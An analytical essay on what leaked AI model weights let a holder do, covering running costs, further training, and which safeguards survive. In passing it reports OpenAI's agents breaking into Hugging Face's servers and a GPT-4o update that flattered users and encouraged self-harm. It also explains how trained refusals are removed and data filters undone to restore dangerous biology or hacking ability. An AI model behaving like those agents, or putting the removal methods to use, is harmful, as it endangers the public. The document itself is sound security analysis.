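At 1,000 agents, renting appears to be slightly cheaper than buying from Mistral, but Mistral's price is different from what it costs Mistral to run the model. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of a B200 at $1.73 an hour for a very large cloud company that owns it, about a fifth of what Nebius charges. At that rate, an agent-day on the shared server would cost $3.32 instead of $16.32. SemiAnalysis's *Agentic Inference Costs* supports a figure of this size. It puts the cost of running DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, at about $0.011 per million tokens in long agent sessions on B300s. If those tokens include stored history, as such a low cost suggests, the 206 million tokens in the example would cost $2.27.

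Large providers also have more users, and a mixture of experts needs a lot of them to run cheaply. Once the processors have read an expert's weights, they can apply them to every token that needs that expert. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* says that each token uses four of 128 experts, plus one that all tokens share. If the router chose experts equally often, a batch of B tokens would need this share of them:

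1 − (1 − 4/128)^B

A single token uses 3 per cent of the experts, and the processors read about 30 gigabytes to produce it. A batch of 100 tokens uses 96 per cent, so the processors read nearly the whole model, but only about 6 gigabytes per token. With 1,000 tokens in the batch, they read 0.6 gigabytes per token.

The measured savings are smaller but still large. In SemiAnalysis's results for B200s, a million tokens cost $0.77 with about two requests running at once and $0.13 with about 204, though each user of the busier system got slower replies. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 chips, brought the cost down to $0.06 with about 1,200 requests running. A holder with ten agents can't keep such a machine busy the way a provider with many customers can. Mistral's licence also requires a separate agreement to sell access to the model, so a lawful holder can't fill a server with paying customers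 without the company's permission.

Older or less suitable chips cost more to use. In another SemiAnalysis comparison, AMD's MI300X cost about four times as much per token as the B200 on the same Kimi models. Converge Digest reports gains of up to 35-fold over NVIDIA's previous generation, Hopper, for agents that need quick replies, and credits both the newer chips and continued software work.

Some of that software is public, but a leak could omit parts specific to the model. In speculative decoding, for example, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. Someone with only the large model would have to train a new draft model or accept slower output.

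Fast replies are expensive even for the best-equipped provider. In coding sessions with Moonshot's Kimi K3, raising the speed from 100 to 150 tokens a second per user roughly halved the work each chip could do and doubled the cost from $0.15 to $0.30 per million tokens, according to Morph's *InferenceX, explained*. Providers sell such speeds as premium "fast modes", according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, which names Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova as makers of specialised chips for this market. To use these chips, the holder would need access to them and to software that can run the model on them.

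Banerjee's informal post *Why Steal Model Weights?* concludes that even a state such as Russia couldn't undercut OpenAI by selling access to a stolen model. This seems right, but it matters only to a thief who wants to sell access. For someone who can't otherwise use the model, $16 a day for an agent is cheap.

### Traces of training in the weights

Running a model doesn't show how to make a better one. Banerjee says that stolen weights reveal the architecture "but not much else". That slightly understates what they reveal, because weights also contain traces of their training text.

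A model can memorize only a small part of its training text word for word, typically passages that appeared many times. Alibaba trained Qwen2-7B on roughly 7 trillion tokens, which is 28 terabytes of text at about 4 bytes per token. The model's weights fill about 15 gigabytes, nearly 2,000 times less.

A holder who suspects that the developer trained on a particular document can measure the model's loss on it. If the loss is 2.1 per token on ordinary prose but 0.1 on a 200-token passage from the document, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 12 per cent in ordinary prose and 90 per cent in the passage. The passage might be easy to predict anyway, so the holder should also test it on a model that can't have seen it. If only the holder's model predicts the passage well, the developer probably trained on it.

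This test can confirm a guess, but it can't produce a list of the training data. For that, the holder could give the model nothing but the marker that opens a conversation, let it write, and repeat this many thousands of times. A model trained on example conversations tends to write similar ones, so the results could show which kinds of task the developer concentrated on and how it wanted the model to answer. But they would mix memorized text with invention, and the holder would have no sure way to separate the two.

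Banerjee describes a more serious case, in which a company trains a model on its own internal documents and whoever steals the weights can ask the model about the company's methods. A commenter on the post doubted that current models contain such material, and Banerjee thinks a thief who could get the weights would probably have taken many of the secrets already.

The training recipe is harder to recover because the weights are only the result of training, and many different recipes could produce models that behave alike. Practice environments are separate programs, so the weights don't contain them. Someone with the weights might infer from the model's habits that it had practised repairing software, but would still have to build thousands of broken programs and the tests that show when each one works.

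Failed experiments leave no trace in the final model, and they can cost far more than the run that succeeded. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, excluding earlier research and experiments. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for RAND, cites an estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. The hardware had other uses, so the difference isn't just the cost of failed experiments, but the final run was clearly a small part of what DeepSeek needed.

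### Know-how as a separate asset

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this kind of knowledge "algorithmic insights", meaning techniques and design know-how that make AI systems substantially better. These insights include ways to train a model, improve it after the main training and run it efficiently. The term also covers harnesses, but not the weights or raw data.

The value of these insights comes from how much computing they save. Between 2012 and 2023, the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, equivalent to getting nearly three times as much from the same chips each year. The computation that developers used to train frontier models also grew about fivefold a year. Together these give

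3 × 5 = 15

so a leading developer's effective computing power grew about 15-fold each year. Someone who copied a model and then stood still would fall behind quickly. A holder can use any method that becomes public, however, and so would get at least part of the threefold gain without stealing anything.

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, stolen weights give a thief a ready-to-use capability, whereas a stolen insight gives "a generative advantage" that can improve every later model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. A company that had stolen the technique before its publication would not have gained a model, but could have made all its future models more useful. They conclude that some insights are worth more than any single model.

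Sella Nevo, one of the report's authors, in 2024 called the pieces missing from a weight leak "fairly small potatoes". That is compatible with the report's claim, because Nevo was comparing the missing pieces with the cost of producing the weights, while the later report is about building the next generation of models.

According to the report, a training method is of little use to someone without the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, though they could sell it to someone better equipped. Some insights stay valuable for years and others for only a few weeks, until another company makes the same discovery. The researchers drew on 20 experts and a review of published work, and they didn't try to measure how much a particular theft would help. They argue convincingly that know-how has strategic value, but they don't show how far behind a holder of the weights would be without it.

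A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its researchers need to discuss their methods, and the most important ones are sometimes short enough to explain in conversation. Someone with stolen weights might therefore get the missing know-how by hiring one of the developer's former employees.

### Further training without the original recipe

A holder can also improve the model by training it further, which takes much more memory than running it. Standard training methods use about 16 bytes for each weight, to store the weight, its latest adjustment and several running averages. For Mistral Large 4, this comes to 16.8 terabytes, or the memory of 94 B200s. An adapter is far smaller than the model, so training one needs little more than the memory for the frozen model and the calculations in progress.

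The computing cost is modest for an organization that can afford a thousand agents. By the formula C = 6 × N × D, training the model on another trillion tokens would take

6 × 49 × 10⁹ × 10¹² ≈ 2.9 × 10²³ operations

A B200 working at 40 per cent of its peak speed would need about 91,000 hours, so 96 of them would take about six weeks and cost about $770,000 at Nebius's price. Recovery training, which repairs a damaged model, usually needs far fewer tokens, but the aim here is to add abilities the original didn't have.

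A short period of extra training can improve a model substantially. Mistral continued reinforcement learning for three weeks between the preview and the release. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, rose from 28 per cent (Mistral's own measurement) to 41 per cent, while the model wrote 30 per cent fewer tokens. Even if Mistral had used all 3,800 of its training chips throughout, renting them at $8.50 an hour each would have cost about $16 million.

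A holder with the same money might gain much less, because Mistral already had the environments, the scoring rules and a team that knew the model. If each attempt at a practice task took an hour, the thousand agents in the table could make 24,000 attempts a day for about 70 cents each. It is harder to supply 24,000 worthwhile tasks and score each one in a way the model can't cheat.

Cursor's Composer 2 is better evidence of what outsiders can do, because Cursor started from the weights of Moonshot's Kimi model without Moonshot's training recipe. But Cursor had records of real programming sessions and a product in which to test the result. It also trained the model heavily. One of its employees said that the Kimi base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used for the final model, and Cursor's own training for the rest. Cursor's case shows that an outsider can develop someone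 else's model further, but not that it can do so with little computing or without good data.

The model can supply some of that data. A thousand agents would write about 2 billion tokens a day, and the holder could use this text to train a smaller model, a method called distillation. OpenAI used it on a large scale to make gpt-oss, according to SemiAnalysis. The larger gpt-oss model came close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models, on the company's main reasoning tests. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also list distillation among the methods that helped DeepSeek compete with American developers. Someone who has the weights can copy the model's probabilities for every possible next token, while a customer of a closed service usually sees little more than the text.

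Distillation mostly moves an existing ability into a model that needs less compute. To improve on the original, the holder needs a way to separate good outputs from bad ones. Tests can do this for software, and a proof checker can for some mathematics, so progress in these fields could continue for some time without the developer's data. In fields without a reliable check, the model's mistakes would go into the training data along with its good answers.

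The holder could also set the model to work on AI research. Banerjee imagines an unreleased model that makes such research five times as fast, which would be far more valuable than a model that only does office work, but the number is hypothetical. In Li and colleagues' small-scale experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 did improve another company's model by revising its harness, but it worked on tasks with automatic scores and never changed the weights. Running larger experiments would take chips away from the holder's other agents, and the model would have to repeat many of the developer's failures to learn what the developer already knew.

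## Which safeguards survive once the weights are out

A developer that sells access to a model limits what people can do with it through three layers of safeguards, and a leak of the weights affects each layer very differently. The first layer is controls outside the model, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests, monitoring of customers' traffic and account bans. The second is refusals trained into the weights. The third and deepest is the absence of dangerous information, which the developer has removed from the model or kept out of the training data.

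### Controls on the developer's servers

Leaked weights don't include the developer's outside controls, such as monitoring and account bans. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a recent case in which Anthropic discovered that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had misused its models, and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this only because the requests passed through its systems. If the same people had been running Claude's weights on their own machines, Anthropic would not have seen their requests, and there would have been no accounts to ban.

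A developer also can no longer correct mistakes once the weights are out. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month and which OpenAI could not recall.

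In their October 2026 guidance, Microsoft and NVIDIA more cautiously describe safeguards run by a provider as "no longer universally enforceable", according to Help Net Security. The guidance advises companies that host open weights to add their own filters, access limits and human review, but someone who obtained the weights to misuse them has no reason to follow that advice.

### Trained refusals

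Trained refusals are part of the weights, but anyone who can modify the weights can remove them cheaply and with little loss of ability. Modified copies are common. CBS News reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", a nickname for models with their refusals removed. That number doesn't measure misuse, because it probably includes many small models and several compressed copies of the same one, and some users have good reasons to want fewer refusals. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models in its investigation because the guardrails on Claude Opus and Fable had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack.

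Refusals can also weaken by accident. According to the Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance, compressing, merging or fine-tuning a model can weaken its protections without hurting its performance on tasks. Someone who repairs damaged weights from a leak has to train the model further, so the repaired model might refuse less often than the original.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, it assumed that attackers would remove the model's refusals and tried to find out how dangerous the model could then become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which assumed an attacker with skilled engineers, good training software, specialist data and at least $1 million of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

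The researchers first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. They then trained one version for biology, where it could use a web browser, and another for cybersecurity, where it practised on 264 hacking puzzles from public competitions. They wanted to see whether either version would reach the level that OpenAI's safety rules call "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

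The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. OpenAI compared it on four internal tests with o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below High. It beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

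The cybersecurity version hardly improved. Its gain on the professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and without hints it failed every exercise on a simulated network. OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached the High capability level in either field. Three outside expert groups reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their recommendations.

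This is fairly good evidence about gpt-oss but weak evidence about stronger models. Most of the hacking failures came from the model's general weaknesses as an agent. It misjudged how long commands would take, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. A developer could fix such weaknesses without any hacking data, and the break-in at Hugging Face shows that OpenAI's later agents can attack real systems. Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

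The test also didn't establish a true upper limit for gpt-oss, because the specialist training data was limited, the harness was simple, and the researchers didn't put back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also compared gpt-oss with other open models to see how much danger it would add to what was already available. They acknowledge that this comparison has a weakness, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each was only slightly more capable than the last.

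A leaked closed model could be worse than a planned release. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product it had launched a few weeks earlier, as High capability in biology. Casper and colleagues note that developers of closed models often rely on classifiers and enforcement of their usage rules. They can therefore sell access to a model they would not consider safe to publish. If the weights leaked, the model would be just as capable but would lack those controls.

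### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

OpenAI filtered hazardous content from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. To measure the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general ability but was trained without this cut to its biology data. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. The researchers suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology, though elsewhere they say that restoring the filtered documents could help. A simpler explanation for the result is that halving the data removed too little, since a model can often learn a fact from half as many documents.

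O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered much more strictly. They listed terms common in papers on dangerous biology, then dropped every document that contained at least two of them, about 8 per cent of the main training data. They trained one model with 6.9 billion weights on the rest and another on the unfiltered data. The filtered model did as well as the other on unrelated subjects but scored near chance on one of their two main tests of knowledge related to biological threats. It also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subject, whereas most earlier protections had failed within a few hundred steps.

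The researchers also tested circuit breaking, which is applied after the main training and scrambles the model's internal processing of a dangerous subject. It quickly stopped working when they trained the model on harmless encyclopaedia text. The same training didn't change the filtered model's scores on biological threats. Recovery training for a damaged leak often uses ordinary text, so it could bring back knowledge that a developer had only suppressed, but not knowledge that the model had never learned.

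The 305 million tokens are only 0.06 per cent of the number on which O'Brien and colleagues trained the model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, take this as roughly the amount needed to undo the filter and estimate that one such run costs about $50. If the same number of tokens were enough for Mistral Large 4, the run would take about 28 B200-hours and cost about $240. A larger model might need many more tokens, but even a hundred times as many would cost only $24,000.

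Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar experiment on models that predict protein sequences, with up to 3 billion weights. They removed all viral proteins from the training data, which made the models worse on viruses but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Further training on the missing proteins restored the largest model's ability to predict viral sequences. This cost between $47 and $79 and used at most about 0.4 per cent as much computation as the original training.

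These prices don't include the cost of finding suitable data and someone who knows how to use it. Most viral protein sequences are public, but the dangerous-biology text that O'Brien and colleagues used is available only by application, and other subjects may have no ready-made collection. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone isn't a strong safeguard and that controlling access to the data may also be necessary.

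Other researchers have looked for filters that are harder to undo. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They report a 7,000-fold slowdown for their largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights. The slowdown is

S = C_filtered / C_unfiltered

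where C_filtered is the computation they spent on the filtered model and C_unfiltered is the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. It measures how little medicine the model learned, and it doesn't mean that an attacker would need 7,000 times as much computing to teach it. In their test of that, the filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens as a model whose medical knowledge they had suppressed after training. Filtering whole documents gave a factor of only 1.5.

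*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further by filtering out medical text and suppressing medical knowledge during training. The table compares the four studies.

| Study | Largest model | What the researchers left out | Effort needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | Documents related to biological threats | More than 10 times as much training as for protections added afterwards |
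| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medical words and phrases | 13 times as many tokens as for knowledge suppressed afterwards |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | $47 to $79 of computing |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medical text, with active suppression | Over 20 times as many tokens as for filtering alone |

These large multiples apply to very low costs. Twenty times $50 is only $1,000. It is also unclear whether filtering is harder to undo in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite. The difference may come from how much data the models were originally trained on. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more data, so the share could fall even if the number of tokens needed to recover rose, whereas Maiwald and colleagues gave every model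 the same amount.

Casper and colleagues think filtering can work for whole fields of science but works poorly for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies, such as rudeness. They consider it an open question whether filtering can separate harmful abilities from closely related useful ones, such as attacking computer systems and defending them. This is probably the most serious gap for an autonomous coding agent, because fixing a security flaw takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting one.

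### Relearning from nothing

Suppose that a released model shows no knowledge of a dangerous subject on any test. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove that it could still learn the subject quickly. Their simplest example is a model with one weight, a. The input x is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is x itself, and the model's output is

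a × x

If a is 0, the output is always 0 and gives no information about the answer. Training adjusts a to reduce the squared error, which is

L = ½ × (a × x − x)² = ½ × (a − 1)²

because x² is always 1. At a = 0 the slope of this curve is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves a to 1, and every answer is then correct. The input already contained everything the task required, and the model was missing only the connection to the output.

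Rosati and colleagues then built a larger version around Pythia-160M, a small open language model, to sort news articles into four topics. They left the language model unchanged and added a few small matrices to turn its internal numbers into a choice of topic. One of these matrices contained only zeros, so the output was the same for every article. They trained only that matrix, on 64 articles at a time. The model typically passed 70 per cent accuracy after one training step, and after 500 it sorted 85 per cent of new articles correctly.

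Other versions had smaller numbers in the matrix before the blank one. When those numbers were 2 per cent of their original size, training typically took 306 steps to pass 70 per cent, and at 1.5 per cent, none of five runs got there within 500 steps. All of these versions had the same outputs before training, so no test of their answers could have shown which would learn quickly. The slow versions weren't truly resistant, because larger training steps would have restored the original speed.

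The experiment worked because Pythia had already learned from ordinary text to distinguish topics such as sport and business. It shows that zero measured ability doesn't prove resistance. It doesn't show that a model can recover facts it has never seen, which someone would still have to supply.

Rosati and colleagues also challenge the results of *Deep Ignorance*. They rescaled some of the weights in its published models, which left the outputs unchanged but altered how quickly the models learned. They then trained each version on about 1,170 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and tested it on 100 new ones, on which guessing would score 25 per cent.

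| Model | Score on training questions (%) | Score on new questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 |

They conclude that the earlier signs of resistance were "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning that they came from how the published files represented the model. The last row supports this, since an unfiltered model can be made to look resistant without removing any knowledge. But the claim is too strong, because the faster filtered model still scored 6 points below the unfiltered one on new questions, although three runs and 100 questions are too few to be sure of a gap that size.

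The questions are also a poor measure of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the full set, so for their own multiple-choice test they kept only the 868 questions that other models couldn't guess from the answers alone. Rosati and colleagues used 1,273, which must include many that a model can guess. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning how to take the test. They argue convincingly for a more modest conclusion, that filtering can slow an attacker down but a test of the released model can't guarantee that it will.

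### Lost ability and lost restraint

An agent doesn't need to have learned a fact if it can look it up. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage that contained the answer, the models did well on questions about dangerous biology. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no protection they tested withstood further training combined with supplied passages. They note that a person could use a search engine directly, so a model that only repeats what it finds would add little. That argument is less reassuring for an agent that can combine many sources and act on the result.

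The software that a weight leak leaves behind makes the system both more useful and more restrained. Without the original harness, tools and memory, the agent is less capable. Without the developer's classifiers and monitoring, it will also do things that the original system would have blocked. (A release that keeps part of the model on the developer's servers can avoid this for as long as nobody rebuilds the missing part.)

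Someone who holds leaked weights is more likely to restore the system's lost abilities than its lost safeguards. They have good reason to rebuild the harness, and public substitutes already perform nearly as well as the originals on coding tasks. They may also restore safeguards that protect them, such as a sandbox that stops the agent from deleting their files. But a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons protects other people, and someone who wants that help won't build one.

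## Whether incomplete disclosure still creates strategic risk

Someone who restores a model from leaked weights gains much of the developer's ability without most of its safeguards. Whether this endangers the public, or helps one company or country against another, depends partly on what else that person could have used. Strong models are free to download, so a leak adds to the danger mainly when the restored model is better than those.

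NTIA recommends this comparison for planned open releases and calls the difference "marginal risk". It would compare a new open model with closed models, other technologies such as search engines, and weights that people can already download. It also warns that the existence of one unsafe open model doesn't make it wise to publish another. The same test suits leaks, but most of the evidence comes from models that are already public, so proof that a model is dangerous may come only after its weights are out.

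### Training costs and the value of a copy

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, the cost of training GPT-4 would pay for almost 16 trillion tokens. Nevo, a co-author, told Rodriguez and Harris that a thief would probably save much more, because these figures leave out talent and infrastructure. He thought a theft might give an attacker "years of advantage".

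Banerjee doubts that stolen weights are worth the more than $100 million that other states might pay, because a buyer can download a model only a couple of months behind. This answers the cost argument well, since a copy can be worth less than the original cost to make. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue of more than $65 billion a year. A thief who wanted a model for ordinary programming would be taking a large risk for something they could get almost for free.

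The cost argument is weaker still when the copy is incomplete, because the copy's value doesn't fall in proportion to what is missing. A copy at a quarter of the original precision may be worth nearly as much as the original, while half of the layers, chosen at random, may be worth nothing, even though they cost the developer tens of millions of dollars to train.

Nevo made his estimate of "years" in August 2024, comparing a thief who has the weights with one who doesn't. Better free models have since improved the position of a thief without them. But he separates misuse, which worries him more, from competition between countries. If a model can help someone do something terrible, he says, it doesn't become safer when its developer has a better one a few months later. Banerjee's argument doesn't fully answer this. Newer closed models don't reduce the extra danger from a leak. Only an equally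 capable open model does, because the same danger then exists without the leak.

### Permanent copies

A developer cannot recall leaked weights. The British government's AI Security Institute makes the same point about deliberate releases in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), which describes the risk from highly cyber-capable open models as "persistent and irreversible". But anyone who obtains the weights still needs hardware to run them. NTIA notes that people are more likely to run large models in commercial data centres, where takedown requests have a better chance of working. A hosting company could refuse to run a known stolen model, but a state with its own data centres wouldn't need one.

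A secret theft and a public leak create different risks. Banerjee thinks a state would probably keep stolen weights to itself, because admitting the theft would hurt it diplomatically. A developer that had trained the model to react to a secret phrase could also prove ownership, at least if the thief let outsiders use the model. Whoever holds the weights secretly gains an advantage over everyone else, while a public leak spreads that advantage among rivals, criminals and defenders. The developer also at least knows about a public leak.

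An incomplete copy of a model's weights is more dangerous than it first appears because its holder can keep it indefinitely. Someone with an unusable fragment today might later obtain the missing part, a better repair method or cheaper chips. However, any advantage the fragment offers over free models shrinks as those models improve.

### Combining separate leaks

Two incomplete leaks may add up to a complete one. Suppose two people each obtain six of the seven files that hold gpt-oss-120b's weights, and each is missing one at random. The chance that they are missing different files is 6/7, or 86 per cent, and in that case they have the whole model between them. More generally, if each of n leaks contains a random share p of a model's experts, together they contain

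1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each leak contains a random half of the model's experts, two leaks together contain 75 per cent of them on average, and three contain 87.5 per cent. Real leaks would probably overlap more, because people who copy from the same folder tend to get the same files.

Nevo's example suggests how likely repeated leaks might be. If 50 employees can read the weights and each has a 2 per cent chance of ever leaking them, the chance that none does is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. The chance of at least two leaks is about 26 per cent. The 2 per cent figure is illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the employees act independently.

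Layers leaked from different versions of a model might work poorly together, because continued training may change every weight slightly. Leaks of different kinds, such as weights and software, are easier to combine. Anyone who had obtained Claude's weights after March 2026 could have used them with the Claude Code software that Anthropic accidentally exposed. But public harnesses would have worked nearly as well for ordinary coding, so combining leaks matters most when each supplies something with no public substitute.

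### The obstacles that remain

Banerjee also argues that the risk is low because of what a thief doesn't get, chiefly chips and know-how. But not having these would stop only some holders of the weights, since a state that wants a few hundred agents for hacking may already have the chips.

The holder also gets no updates. This is a serious handicap for a business, because its customers would move to better models. It matters less to someone with one fixed purpose, and can even help, because the provider can't change or withdraw the model once it is in use. AISI lists this as a benefit of open weights, and a thief would have the same advantage.

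Free models may make the theft unnecessary as well as unprofitable. AISI estimates that a hacking exercise of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' list prices. DeepSeek's model got less far in the exercise, so these prices aren't directly comparable. But a thief would have to expect a large improvement over the free models to justify stealing weights, finding chips and repairing the model. The size of that improvement depends on how far the free models trail the stolen one.

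### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by how long ago a closed model first reached the best open model's score. In October 2025 it found an average lag of about three months. In May 2026 it reported a lag of four months, or 8 points on the index, for the period since January.

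The 8-point gap allows for a longer estimate. Epoch compares it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took more than eight months to go from one to the other. Frontier models improve in jumps, so the same gap can look like four months or eight depending on which models and dates one uses.

Individual scores are also uncertain. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, and Epoch gives it 151.6 points, with a range of 148.4 to 159.3. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed 151.6 by November 18, 2025, which implies a lag of at least five months. At the bottom of the range, the lag would be more than eight months, because GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025. At the top, Kimi would have been ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 157.7. If some errors affect all the models alike, the gap is less uncertain than this range implies.

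The newest general measurement uses a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The gap had grown to 93 days by December 3 because no better open model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

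The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that on Epoch's Cyber ECI, which covers only cybersecurity tests, GLM-5.3 is at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

| Measurement | Date | Subject | Lag |
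|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 3 months for the best open model, 6 for the best American one |

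AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran it ten times on a simulated attack on a company network, whose 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such exercises, and it can't tell whether the model stalled for lack of hacking skill or of persistence.

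If the gap between frontier and free models is larger on long tasks, a complete leak of a frontier model would be most valuable for those tasks. But damaged and compressed copies are also most likely to fail on long tasks, so an incomplete copy may lose the abilities that free models can't yet match.

Public tests probably understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Developers can train on public tests, which would inflate any model's scores. Applying the same ratio to Epoch's four-month lag gives nearly eight months. The post notes that tests may also overstate the lag, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly.

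Government testers have found larger differences than the averages show. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it was released, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. When CAISI and AISI later tested Kimi K3 together, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

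The lead can disappear on narrower tests. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of financial research. A leaked frontier model might therefore give a thief no advantage in that kind of work, but an advantage of half a year or more in hacking.

### How a leak loses value

Raschka's dates make it possible to follow one model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights, which puts Fable's release on September 1, 2026. Suppose that someone had leaked Fable's weights. The time for which the leak would offer something better than the best free model is

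E = day an open model catches up − day of the leak − days needed to rebuild

The table gives E for several dates. It also assumes, purely for illustration, that Anthropic had finished the model two months before selling it.

| Day of the leak | Status of the model | E with immediate use | E after a 60-day rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1 | Finished but internal | 126 days | 66 days |
| September 1 | Released that day | 64 days | 4 days |
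| October 1 | On sale for a month | 34 days | 0 |
| November 4 | Matched by Kimi K3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 |

A missing configuration file or a damaged layer can therefore remove most of a leak's value without making the model unusable. Someone who took two months to repair a released model would finish just before an equally capable one became freely available, whereas the internal model would still be worth having after the same delay.

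The table assumes that the repair restores all of the model's performance. On Artificial Analysis's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Amazon Ergo scored 323. Closed models had reached those levels 84 days apart. A repaired copy that lost 14 points would perform like a closed model almost three months older, and free models would catch up with it sooner.

These numbers are lower limits if the index misses abilities that matter to the holder. At the lag Barry measured for cyber tasks, a model leaked on the day of its release would keep its lead for six to seven months instead of two. Raschka points out that companies may have reached a given score earlier with private models. Outsiders can't measure how much earlier, so they can't know how much longer a leaked internal model would stay valuable.

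Even Banerjee regards unreleased models as an exception, provided that they speed up AI research. Suppose that such a model makes research m times as fast as the best free model does. Over E days, its holder would gain

G = (m − 1) × E

extra days of progress. With m = 5, Banerjee's hypothetical figure, 66 days of exclusive use would bring 264 extra days of progress. With m = 1.2, they would bring 13. The case for a large strategic risk therefore depends mainly on how much the model speeds up research, which is much harder to measure than its score on a test.

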